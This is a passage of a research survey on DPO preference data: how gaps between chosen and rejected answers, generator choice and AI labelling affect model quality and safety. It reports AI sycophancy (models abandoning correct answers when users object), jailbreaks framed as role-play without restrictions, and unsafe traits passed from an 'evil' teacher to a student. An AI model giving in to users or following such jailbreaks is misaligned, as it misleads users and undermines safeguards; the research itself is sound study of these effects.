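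| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B only | 57.6 |
| Both kinds of pair | 60.4 |

Better generators and a better judge did not improve results at first. Ettinger and colleagues think this was because the new generators were all so good that the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed. Using worse rejected answers then improved results. Always rejecting the worst answer raised the score from 56.3 to 57.4, which is good evidence that the gap matters because the chosen answer stayed the same.

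Combining both kinds of pair improves on the Qwen3 pairs alone, but about 70% of the extra gain comes from one reasoning benchmark, BigBench-Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9.

A wide gap can also include differences the developer doesn't want, such as length. Qwen3 32B tends to write longer answers than Qwen3 0.6B, and in a fifth of the pairs the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer (a token is a word or part of one). For conversational prompts, Ai2 kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by no more than 100 tokens. This lowered some scores, particularly in mathematics, but the model's answers were easier to read and the model improved more during later reinforcement learning.

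More pairs didn't always help either. Scores on AlpacaEval and a logic test stopped improving at roughly 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, which is consistent with the theoretical risk of training for too long. Adding coding prompts even lowered coding scores; pairs about code improve a model's coding only if the chosen answers contain better code than the rejected ones.

### Counting the differences that don't matter

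Huang and Goyal agree that the gap matters, but they also count the irrelevant differences that come with it. Their measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM), is

$$\mathrm{DCRM}(y_w,y_l)=\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the chosen answer's reward-model score minus the rejected answer's. The edit distance $e_\Delta$ is the number of token changes needed to turn one answer into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the reference model's log-probabilities for the two answers. A high DCRM means a large improvement in quality from few changes.

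Suppose two answers about the smoke alarm differ in 30 tokens ($e_\Delta = 30$), mainly because one recommends a new battery and the other recommends the drawer. With $r_\Delta = 1$ and $p_\Delta = 15$, the DCRM is $0.231/46 = 0.0050$. Another pair has a wider quality gap, with $r_\Delta = 1.5$, but the chosen answer also has emojis, headings and a different tone. If $e_\Delta = 200$ and $p_\Delta = 60$, the DCRM is $0.318/261 = 0.0012$. The second pair scores only a quarter as high despite its wider quality gap, because the model could learn the emojis instead of the advice.

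Huang and Goyal trained several small models with DPO on answers to the UltraFeedback prompts. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4o-mini.

| Who wrote the answers | How the preferred answer was picked | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before DPO) | | 12.57% | 14.15% |
| The trained model | Reward model | 22.36% | 22.80% |
| Llama-3-8B | Reward model | 19.59% | 27.81% |
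| Gemma-2-9B | Reward model | 15.89% | 24.57% |
| Mistral-7B | Reward model | 15.49% | 19.43% |
| Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B | Reward model | 14.13% | 20.01% |
| Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B | Always Gemma | 13.26% | 17.79% |

The last figure for LLaMA-3.2-1B is uncertain. The paper's main results give 10.31%, but its appendix gives 17.79% and lists 10.31% under a different dataset, in which Gemma always beats Llama-3-8B. The appendix's figure is probably correct.

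LLaMA-2-7B did best when trained on its own answers, but LLaMA-3.2-1B did better when trained on answers from Gemma-2-9B or Llama-3-8B than on its own. For both models, training on pairs whose two answers came from the same generator mostly worked better than training on pairs that mixed answers from Gemma and Mistral.

That comparison isn't quite fair because the single-source pairs used the best and worst of five samples, while the mixed pairs had only one sample from each model. So Huang and Goyal also drew five answers each from Gemma and Mistral and picked the mixed pair with the widest reward gap. The average gap was wider than in LLaMA-2-7B's own pairs, but the win rate reached only 16.20%. The gap alone can't explain this model's results. Picking mixed pairs by DCRM instead raised the win rate to 16.82%. For LLaMA-3.2-1B, picking by DCRM gave 24.53% and picking by the widest gap gave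 21.72%.

Across the datasets tested, DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the gain on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone, so it accounts for about a third of the variation in the gains. Its predictions are wrong for some datasets. The pairs in which Gemma always beats Llama-3-8B have nearly twice the DCRM of the Gemma and Mistral pairs labelled by the reward model, but training on them lowered LLaMA-3.2-1B's score to 10.31%, while training on the Gemma and Mistral pairs raised it to 20.01%.

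The formula also favours pairs of similar answers, which other researchers say cause falling probabilities. When Huang and Goyal ignored the reward gap and picked only the pairs with the most similar answers, LLaMA-2-7B reached just 14.81%, so similarity helps only if there is still a real difference in quality.

### Why the same rule helped one model and hurt another

Both teams tried always preferring the stronger model's answer, with opposite results.

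| | Geng and colleagues | Huang and Goyal |
|---|---|---|
| Generators | Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | Gemma-2-9B over Mistral-7B |
| Agreement between the rule and an AI labeller | 80.5% | about 70% |
| Trained model | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat |
| AlpacaEval, before and after | 12.2 → 36.1 | 12.57 → 13.26 |
| GSM8K, before and after | 76.0 → 83.4 | 23.28 → 18.62 |

Huang and Goyal say such pairs made the model worse. On AlpacaEval, only the raw win rate fell, from 10.43% to 8.99%, while the length-controlled rate rose slightly. The model also did worse on other tests, including GSM8K and Arena-Hard, which is also scored by an AI judge. The choice of benchmarks can't explain the conflict between the two studies, since GSM8K scores rose in one and fell in the other.

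Wrong labels explain some of it. Relabelling the Gemma and Mistral answers with the reward model raised LLaMA-2-7B's GSM8K score from 18.62 to 22.16. But relabelling hardly changed Geng and colleagues' results, although GPT-4o disagreed with a fifth of their labels.

The generators' families probably matter more. Gemma uses many more emojis and much more bold text than Mistral. If Gemma's answer is always chosen, these habits identify the chosen answer as reliably as any other feature does. Of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most in LLaMA-2-7B's answers after training, five were emojis and most of the others were formatting marks. When the reward model labels the pairs, Mistral's answer is chosen about 30% of the time, which weakens the link between style and preference. Two Qwen models of different sizes presumably share more of their style, so quality is a clearer difference between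 their answers. Geng and colleagues read some of their pairs and found cases where only the 3B model was correct, and others where it gave more detail or showed its reasoning than the 1.5B model did.

Other results fit this explanation. The Gemma-over-Llama-3-8B pairs had a reward gap twice as wide as the Gemma-over-Mistral pairs but still hurt LLaMA-3.2-1B. The orca_dpo_pairs dataset also uses a fixed rule to pair answers from different model families, and Ivison and colleagues got a very small gain from it. Olmo 3's successful pairs came from one family, but so did the search-model pairs that hurt Qwen3-8B, so a shared family isn't enough to make a pair useful.

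The starting models also differed. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had received no preference training, while Meta had already trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with RLHF. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had also already received preference training, gained only 0.4 points from same-family pairs. But earlier preference training can't fully explain the different results, because LLaMA-2-7B-Chat still improved a great deal when it trained on its own answers. Geng and colleagues also searched for good training settings, while Huang and Goyal report one learning rate for all their runs. Neither team ran the obvious test, which is to compare same-family and mixed-family pairs with everything else fixed.

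### The case for better chosen answers

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, challenge the importance of the gap more directly. They argue that wide gaps seem to help mainly because datasets with wide gaps tend to have better chosen answers. They also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which makes their results easier to compare with those of Geng and colleagues.

A reward model sorted five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt from best to worst. When the best answer was always the chosen one, AlpacaEval scores ranged only from 33.6 to 36.5, depending on the quality of the rejected answer. When the worst answer was always the rejected one, better chosen answers raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5, but they also widened the gap between the two answers.

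Another experiment separates the two. The table lists six datasets by the average reward-model score of their chosen answers, with higher (less negative) scores being better.

| Score of chosen answers | Gap to rejected answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

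With the same chosen answers, widening the gap from 1.34 to 4.51 added only 0.8 points. Raising the chosen answers' scores from −5.15 to −2.98, with almost the same gap, added 8.7 points. This is strong evidence that the quality of the chosen answer mattered more than the gap on AlpacaEval, over the range tested.

This result contradicts delta learning less than it seems to. Geng and colleagues found that widening the gap stops helping beyond a certain size, and even the smallest gap in the table may be past that point. They also saw smaller gains when the chosen answers were much worse than the trained model's own. That may have happened here, since UltraFeedback's pool contains weak models that could have written many of the low-scoring chosen answers. Even so, the dataset with the worst chosen answers in the table raised the AlpacaEval score from 12.7 to 21.3.

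Pan and colleagues support their view with a formula for the model that DPO would produce if it minimised its loss completely:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the probabilities of answer $y$ among the chosen and the rejected answers, which are drawn independently. If $\beta = 1$ and the reference model wrote the rejected answers, the result is exactly $\pi_w$. Pan and colleagues conclude that it is unreasonable to expect a model to be much better than the chosen answers it was trained on.

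But developers usually set $\beta$ to 0.1 or less, and the formula then predicts the opposite. Suppose 60% of the chosen answers blame the battery, compared with 40% of the rejected answers and 40% of the reference model's. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model would blame the battery 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises the ratio of chosen to rejected frequencies to the tenth power, and the figure is above 99.9%. Developers stop training long before the loss reaches its minimum, but the same amplification may have turned three headings into 81.

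Another of their theorems states that DPO can't make a good answer more likely if that answer never appears in the data. This would hold if training on one answer didn't affect the others. In real models it does, which is how Tülu could learn to write better answers than the ones from small Qwen and Llama models that it was trained on.

The two teams also got different results from SFT. Pan and colleagues found that plain SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers raised the AlpacaEval score from 12.7 to 35.8, close to the 37.6 from a version of DPO that took its rejected answers from the current model. Geng and colleagues found that SFT on chosen answers from weaker models made the model worse. The most likely reason is that the best UltraFeedback answers were better than Tülu's own, so Tülu could improve by copying them. A generator's benchmark score doesn't reliably predict whether copying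 will work, because Qwen3 32B far outscored the Olmo development model and SFT on Qwen's answers still failed. A short SFT run on the chosen answers is a more direct test, and if it makes the model worse, any improvement must come from the contrast with the rejected answers.

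## Which source gives the safest model

Most of the results so far measure the quality of a model's answers, but a dataset that improves quality can still make a model less safe. The most direct evidence on safety favours training on a model's own answers. This produces a clearly safer model than one common method, in which developers pair the model's answers with outside ones and always prefer the outside answer. The advantage over using answers from a pool of different generators is much smaller, and it reverses on one of the two measures of harm.

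### Seven datasets and six models

In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues trained six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first ran the same SFT on each model, using 50,000 UltraFeedback examples for general ability and 50,000 PKU-SafeRLHF examples for safety. They then built seven preference datasets from the same 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and trained each model on each dataset with DPO.

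- **Own answers:** the trained model writes several answers, and a reward model picks the best and the worst.
- **Peer pool:** all six models answer, and the reward model picks the best and the worst.
- **All-model pool:** the same, with GPT-4o and four larger open models added.
- **Human-labelled:** the original pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF.
- **Direct pairing (three datasets):** the rejected answer always comes from the trained model. The chosen answer comes from GPT-4o, from a larger open model, or from the original dataset, where it was the preferred answer.

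As is usual with "human-labelled" data, models wrote all these answers, so the experiment doesn't test answers that people wrote. AI also helped with the labels.

To measure safety, Wang and colleagues gave each trained model the first 100 prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful). The attack success rate is the share of answers that scored 5, so a lower rate means a safer model. The last column is a simple average over the six models.

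| Preference data | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B v0.1 | Mistral-7B v0.3 | Qwen-2-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers | 10% | 16% | 1% | 3% | 27% | 29% | 14% |
| All-model pool | 25% | 30% | 4% | 5% | 30% | 39% | 22% |
| Human-labelled | 22% | 27% | 4% | 25% | 35% | 41% | 26% |
| Peer pool | 39% | 26% | 3% | 17% | 45% | 40% | 28% |
| GPT-4o over own | 53% | 56% | 30% | 52% | 66% | 66% | 54% |
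| Larger model over own | 47% | 50% | 33% | 62% | 69% | 68% | 55% |
| Human-chosen over own | 51% | 64% | 31% | 56% | 69% | 68% | 57% |

Every model had its lowest rate when trained on its own answers, and direct pairing gave the three highest rates. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, and models trained on their own answers were again the safest.

The human-labelled pairs and the "human-chosen over own" pairs have the same chosen answers, but the rejected answers come from the original dataset in the first set and from the trained model in the second. That change alone raised the mean attack success rate from 26% to 57%, so poor chosen answers can't explain why direct pairing did so badly.

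General ability hardly depended on the source of the preference data. Wang and colleagues averaged five standard benchmarks, and for any one model the seven averages lay within two percentage points of each other. The individual benchmarks showed a trade-off, however. Training on pairs that preferred GPT-4o's answers gave higher TruthfulQA scores than training on the model's own answers, by 4 to 11 points for each of the six models. But for Mistral-7B v0.3, the GPT-4o pairs gave the lowest score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, at 37% compared with 47% for the human-labelled pairs.

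These benchmark results come from separate models that Wang and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback prompts, so it's unclear how the safety training affected general ability. A model can also reach a low attack success rate by refusing too many requests, which neither AdvBench nor the multiple-choice benchmarks would detect.

### Shortcuts in pairs that are easy to tell apart

Wang and colleagues think direct pairing fails because it gives the model a shortcut, much as Gemma's emojis did in Huang and Goyal's experiment. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers and the trained model wrote the rejected ones, the DPO loss dropped almost to zero within the first few training steps. When the trained model wrote both answers, the loss fell slowly and stayed fairly high.

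At a loss of 0.01, a pair has about a fiftieth of its starting weight. If the model reached that loss by learning GPT-4o's style, it can learn very little about safety from the pairs.

To check how easy it was to tell chosen answers from rejected ones, the team trained a linear classifier, which scores a text by adding up its weighted features. The classifier separated GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly, but when both answers came from the model, the scores for chosen and rejected answers overlapped.

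Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how strong such a shortcut can be. Take some feature that should be irrelevant, such as the use of headings. Let $p_c$ be the share of the chosen generator's answers that have it, and $p_r$ the share of the rejected generator's. If the same two models write every pair, independently of each other, then guessing from this one feature identifies the chosen answer with probability

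$$\mathrm{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert$$

Suppose GPT-4o uses headings in 80% of its answers and the trained model in 10%. Guessing which model wrote an answer from its headings is then right 85% of the time. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the new pairs contain the same cue. The average difference in heading use can also understate the problem. One generator might use more headings in mathematics and the other more in coding. The two gaps would then cancel overall, but a model could still exploit each one.

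When one model writes both answers, $p_c$ and $p_r$ start out equal, and only the labeller's choices can create a difference. In a pool, the cue is less reliable than in direct pairing because no single model writes all the chosen answers. This matches Wang and colleagues' results, in which own answers did best, both pools came next, and direct pairing was far behind.

Curci and colleagues tested the idea on quality rather than safety. When they trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on preference data from many generators with an AI judge, its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.80 points. When a larger and a smaller model from one family wrote every response pair for the same prompts, the average change across several such pairs of generators was −0.14 points. Using more generators, even without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most of the models they tested. These results are less favourable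 to fixed pairs of generators than those of Geng and colleagues, and suggest that generators from the same family can still differ enough in style to create a shortcut.

Wang and colleagues also plotted the classifier's loss against the attack success rate for all their datasets and models. The safest models were trained on pairs of medium difficulty. Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn superficial cues from very easy pairs, while the responses in very hard pairs differ too little in safety to be useful.

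Easy separation does harm when it comes from something other than safety, so the first half of that conclusion needs a qualification. If every chosen answer refused a harmful request and every rejected answer complied, a classifier would separate them easily, but that difference is what a developer wants to teach. In this experiment, easy separation mostly occurred with direct pairing, so the plot doesn't show whether separability caused the harm or only accompanied it.

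The team tried to find the feature responsible, using pairs in which the human response was preferred to the model's own. The attack success rate started at 51%, the same as for Llama-2-7B.

- The trained model's answers were much longer than the chosen ones. Matching the average lengths changed the rate to 49%.
- They contained stray formatting, such as speaker labels and list symbols. Removing it changed the rate to 60%.
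- They also differed from the chosen answers in how closely they addressed the prompt. Keeping only pairs that GPT-4 rated equally relevant changed the rate to 53%.

With 100 prompts, chance could produce changes as large as any of these. Each control removed only one difference, so the model may have used some other cue, or several at once. The controls also did not change the labels, so the trained model's answer was still the rejected one in every pair, whatever it contained.

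### How firm the ranking is

There is a large gap between own answers and direct pairing, but the two methods differ in two ways at once. With own answers, a reward model compares the two texts, whereas direct pairing always marks the trained model's answer as the worse one, even when it is a sound refusal. These models had just been through safety training, so many of their answers to harmful requests were probably refusals, which DPO then made less likely. If GPT-4o also refused, the pair taught the model to prefer GPT-4o's refusal over its own.

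Wang and colleagues describe a version in which a reward model chooses between GPT-4o's answer and the trained model's own, but they don't report results for it. Those results would show how much of the harm comes from not judging which answer is better. GPT-4o scored the models' answers, but favouritism can't explain the gap, because the models trained on GPT-4o's own answers still did badly.

The pools are a fairer comparison, because a reward model labels them the same way it labels the model's own answers. The mean rate is 8 points higher with the all-model pool than with own answers, and 14 points higher with the peer pool. Adding GPT-4o and the larger models to the peer pool lowered the mean rate from 28% to 22%, so answers from stronger models aren't harmful in themselves. They seem to help somewhat when a labeller can reject the bad ones.

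Some of these gaps are too small to trust individually. With 100 prompts each, the standard error of the difference between 27% and 30% is about 6 points if the two results are independent, so the true difference could easily be zero or favour the other source. Own answers beat the all-model pool on all six models, but by a clear margin on only two, both Llamas. If the two sources were equally good and the six comparisons independent, own answers would come out ahead on all six only once in 64 times, so their average advantage is probably real, at least on this test.

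A second measure, the keyword attack success rate, reverses the ranking. It counts an attack as successful unless the answer contains a stock refusal phrase, such as "I apologize".

| Preference data | Mean rate, GPT-4o's judgement | Mean rate, keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers | 14% | 54% |
| All-model pool | 22% | 36% |
| Human-labelled | 26% | 74% |
| Peer pool | 28% | 63% |
| GPT-4o over own | 54% | 77% |
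| Larger model over own | 55% | 85% |
| Human-chosen over own | 57% | 86% |

By the keyword measure, training on the all-model pool is as safe as training on a model's own answers for Llama-3.1-8B, and safer for the other five models. But this measure is cruder than GPT-4o's scoring. For Mistral-7B v0.1 trained on the peer pool, it counts 89% of attacks as successful, whereas GPT-4o gave only 3% of the answers the worst score. One answer from a model trained on its own answers begins by calling the request "not appropriate for this platform", a refusal that a short list of phrases could miss. The all-model pool may do better on keywords because models trained on it refuse in more standard words.

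GPT-4o's judgement has faults too. Given an AdvBench prompt for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities, several models described in general terms what such a script should do but wrote no code. GPT-4o still gave these answers the maximum score of 5. So the score partly measures willingness to comply, whether or not the answer would help anyone do harm. Direct pairing is the worst choice on both measures, but whether a model's own answers or the large pool is best depends on the measure.

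The results also have no row for the models before DPO, so a reader can't tell whether direct pairing made the models more dangerous or just failed to make them safer. The reader also can't tell how much using the models' own answers helped.

### When own answers make a model less safe

Training on a model's own answers can also make it much less safe. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests. A judge model ranked refusals above other answers, and a reward model broke ties. DPO on these pairs lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates on unseen prompts fell by similar amounts.

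The models already refused most of the time, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Training on a pair of similar answers can make both less likely. That happened here, and probability shifted from the refusals to harmful answers.

Razin and colleagues developed a score to find the pairs responsible. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the vectors with which the model internally represents the chosen answer, token by token, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is

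$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the two sums point in the same direction, so a high score indicates similar answers. Among groups of UltraFeedback pairs, those with higher scores had larger falls in the probability of the chosen answers. Edit distance, which Huang and Goyal use in their measure, didn't predict the fall. Discarding high-scoring pairs prevented the loss of refusals, and many of the discarded pairs contained two refusals or two harmful answers.

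This helps reconcile the result with that of Wang and colleagues, whose reward model chose from several answers instead of two. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of refusing any harmful prompt. Two samples will include both a refusal and a harmful answer for 32% of prompts, and five samples will for 67%. Real models refuse some prompts every time and others hardly ever, so both shares would be lower, but more samples still give the labeller a better chance of finding a pair that differs in safety.

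Sampling from the model can't help if it practically never refuses. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Manacá project, 2026) reports three failed attempts to make a small Brazilian-Portuguese model safer with DPO. One attempt used pairs from an existing dataset, and another used pairs that the model generated itself. Training accuracy and margins looked excellent, but the model kept complying with harmful requests. The paper blames a small dataset and the model's strong initial tendency to comply, and it warns developers to test the model's outputs before trusting the training figures.

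### Why a more capable generator can provide a less safe contrast

Geng and colleagues used six tests to measure the safety of their Tülu models before and after DPO on preference pairs from small models. Three tests use unsafe prompts that the model should refuse. The other three use jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request or try to get the model to ignore its rules, for instance by asking it to play a character without restrictions. Higher scores are safer. The second column shows how much better the model that wrote the chosen responses resists jailbreaks than the model that wrote the rejected ones.

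| Preference data | Generators' difference in jailbreak resistance | Refusal of unsafe prompts | Jailbreak resistance | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | | 96.2 | 90.1 | 93.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | +4.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 | 92.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | +6.1 | 96.5 | 82.0 | 89.3 |
| Tülu 3 mixture | (many models) | 95.6 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | −13.5 | 96.3 | 74.7 | 85.5 |

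Every dataset lowered the average safety score, almost entirely because of jailbreaks, while refusal of plain requests barely changed. The two Qwen datasets differed sharply, and the pairs that improved quality most also reduced safety most. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is because Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B. If so, training a model to prefer Qwen 3B's answers would improve its mathematics but also weaken its resistance to jailbreaks. Qwen 3B may be easier to jailbreak because most jailbreaks disguise a request with instructions, which a more capable model follows more faithfully.

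The Llama result shows this explanation is incomplete. Llama 3B is safer than Llama 1B on all six tests, yet training on its answers lowered Tülu's jailbreak resistance by 8 points. Geng and colleagues also suspect the prompts, which all four datasets took from Tülu 3. If the prompts rarely lead to answers that differ in safety, the pairs can't teach the model to be safer, and training for helpfulness may weaken the safety it had already learned.

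The table has no row for the model's own answers, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Wang and colleagues' ranking. The tests also differ, because AdvBench consists of plain requests, the kind on which Tülu's results hardly changed. A model trained on one of these sources could do well on AdvBench and still be vulnerable to jailbreaks.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives much better evidence that a bad trait can pass through the contrast between two generators. It studies a form of sycophancy in which a model answers a factual question correctly, then changes to a wrong answer when the user objects. The researchers tested each of 11 objections, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all the models had first answered correctly.

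Olmo 3 7B gave in 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. In about half of its DPO pairs, the chosen answer comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, and the larger model gives in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone raised the rate to 35%. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, so that the smaller model's answers were chosen, the rate fell to 0.6%.

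Pan and colleagues' formula for DPO predicts this direction, because it favours any trait that is more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones, whether or not the trait improves the answers. By similar reasoning, Blank and colleagues expected the trained model's sycophancy to follow $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates at which the generators of the chosen and rejected answers give in. They trained 15 models on pairs from nine generators in three families, and this quantity accounted for 76% of the variation in sycophancy.

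Reading the preference pairs would not have revealed that training on them increases sycophancy. Only 4% of the dataset is multi-turn conversations, and a search found just 11 examples in which a user corrects a fact, none of them sycophantic. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs had little effect. SFT on the chosen answers raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, while six other contrastive methods raised it at least as much.

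Pairs that GPT-4.1 had chosen from a pool of many generators again did less harm, increasing sycophancy less than half as much as the full dataset did. Tülu 3's own preference data even slightly reduced sycophancy in the 8B model, but replacing its answers with those of Qwen3 32B and 0.6B more than doubled the rate. Giving in to a user is a different failure from helping with a crime, but the same mechanism should apply to any trait on which two generators differ, so a generator's safety record is as relevant as its benchmark scores.

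A student model can also pick up unsafe traits by imitating its teacher. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes a teacher instructed to be evil and a student that learned only from data unrelated to ethics. As the amount of data grew, the share of the student's answers that an AI judge called unsafe rose from 2.0% to 33.7%. The student remained about as likely to begin its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, so a test that checks only for refusals would have missed most of the change. The teacher was an extreme case, and the training didn't use preference pairs.

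### Later comparisons of own and outside answers

More recent safety work has often compared sources through SFT. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Because these models often comply with harmful requests, the researchers told each one that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, then recorded its reasoning and refusal. They used a filter model, Llama Guard 3, to discard unsafe responses, then trained each model on its own remaining responses, with the extra instruction removed from the prompts.

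The table compares this with two datasets from larger models. DeepSeek-R1, a 685B model, wrote the answers in SafeChain, and STAR-1 contains 1,000 selected examples from a larger teacher that followed written safety rules. Each figure averages the harmful-answer rates on three tests and the needless-refusal rate on a fourth, so lower is better.

| Trained model | Before | SafeChain | STAR-1 | Own answers |
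|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2 | 45.3 | 41.9 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.3 | 37.6 | 25.6 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6 | 31.6 | 20.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 | 29.4 | 15.4 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 50.2 | 45.8 | 47.7 | 42.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.7 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.1 | 33.7 | 13.6 | 19.1 |

Training on a model's own answers worked best for six of the seven models, while training on SafeChain made three of the Qwen models less safe. This result agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding, and the comparison also counts needless refusals, which their test did not. But Llama Guard 3 both filtered the models' own answers and judged harm in three of the four tests, which could favour training on those answers. The datasets also differ in size and in how their makers produced them, so the results don't isolate the effect of the source.

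A smaller experiment in *ThinkSafe* keeps the method the same and changes only which model generates the answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B's safety figure improved by 14.3 points when it trained on answers from Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 8.0 when it trained on its own answers, as in the table above. But training on each other's answers damaged both models' reasoning, and Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points on reasoning tests.

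Lee and colleagues also have a theoretical argument for own answers, and it fits this pattern. Let $\alpha$ be the share of a model's answers to a prompt that pass the safety filter, and let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{+}$ be the model's distribution over those answers alone. For any source $r$ that produces only accepted answers,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[r\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}] = -\log\alpha + D_{\mathrm{KL}}[r\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{+}]$$

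The first term is the change a model must make to become safe, whatever the source. If a quarter of the model's answers pass, this term is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. The second term is zero only when the source is the model's own filtered answers, so these require the smallest change. This result holds exactly only for the harmless prompts, because on the others the team instructed the model to refuse, which shifts its answers somewhat. The argument explains why training on a model's own answers should preserve its other abilities. It doesn't show that they make the safest model, because it treats all accepted answers as equally safe.

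The model's own answers also needed that instruction. When Lee and colleagues sampled from Qwen3-8B without it and kept only prompts for which all five answers were safe, the safety figure after training was 21.3, slightly worse than the 19.6 before training. The filter had mostly kept prompts that the model already handled well.

Training on another model's answers can make a model about as safe as training on its own. *STAR-S* (2026) used the same safety rules to generate answers from the model being trained and from three stronger models, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking. SFT on the stronger models' answers made the model about as resistant to jailbreaks as SFT on its own answers, or slightly less resistant.

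In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues at Bilibili (2026) compared two kinds of refusals for the safety pairs of a 1.9B chat model, those written by people and those the model produced when its standing instructions told it to refuse. Training towards the human refusals made the model refuse too often and forget other skills. The team attributes this to the unfamiliar wording, to which the model had originally given a low probability. Training towards the model's own refusals taught it to decline unsafe requests without these side effects. The report gives no figures for the comparison, but the team used the self-generated refusals for its released model.

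Other developers also build safety pairs from a model's own answers and use a separate judge to score them. For LLM-jp-4, each model wrote several answers to every prompt, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored them with separate instructions for helpfulness and safety. The developers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), they then dropped any pair in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the models wouldn't learn to favor answers by length.

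## Whether AI labels can replace human labels, and how large the labeller must be

Most of the safety comparisons changed who wrote the answers, but a developer can also keep the answers fixed and change who judges them. In the most direct test of this kind, people liked models trained on AI labels about as much as models trained on human labels, though the human labels came from ordinary annotators, not experts. The labeller doesn't need to be larger than the trained model, but it must be able to tell good answers from bad ones on the given task. Developers usually need some human labels to check whether it can.

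### How a model labels a pair

Take the two answers about the chirping smoke alarm, one recommending a new battery and the other a drawer. AI labelling usually goes like this:

1. The developer writes a judge prompt. It contains instructions, the question, the two answers under neutral names such as "1" and "2", and a final line asking which is better. It may also include worked examples or ask the labeller to reason first.
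2. The labeller gives each possible next word a probability. If "1" gets 0.45 and "2" gets 0.05, rescaling them to add up to one gives 90% and 10%.
3. The developer swaps the answers and asks again, because models often favour whichever answer comes first or last. If the battery answer gets 90% in one order and 50% in the other, the average is 70%.
4. The developer either rounds this to a plain "chosen" or trains a reward model on the 70% itself, which is called a soft label.

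The judge prompt in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also tells the labeller to ignore order and length, but a labeller may fail to do so.

Soft labels limit what the reward model learns from each pair. Let $t$ be the labeller's probability for the first answer and $\Delta$ the difference between the two answers' scores. The loss is

$$-\,t\log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;(1-t)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

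and it is lowest at $\Delta = \log\frac{t}{1-t}$. A 70% label therefore asks for a difference of 0.85, and a 99% label for 4.6. With a hard label of 100% there is no such point, so training on that pair alone would keep pushing the scores apart.

### Written principles in Constitutional AI

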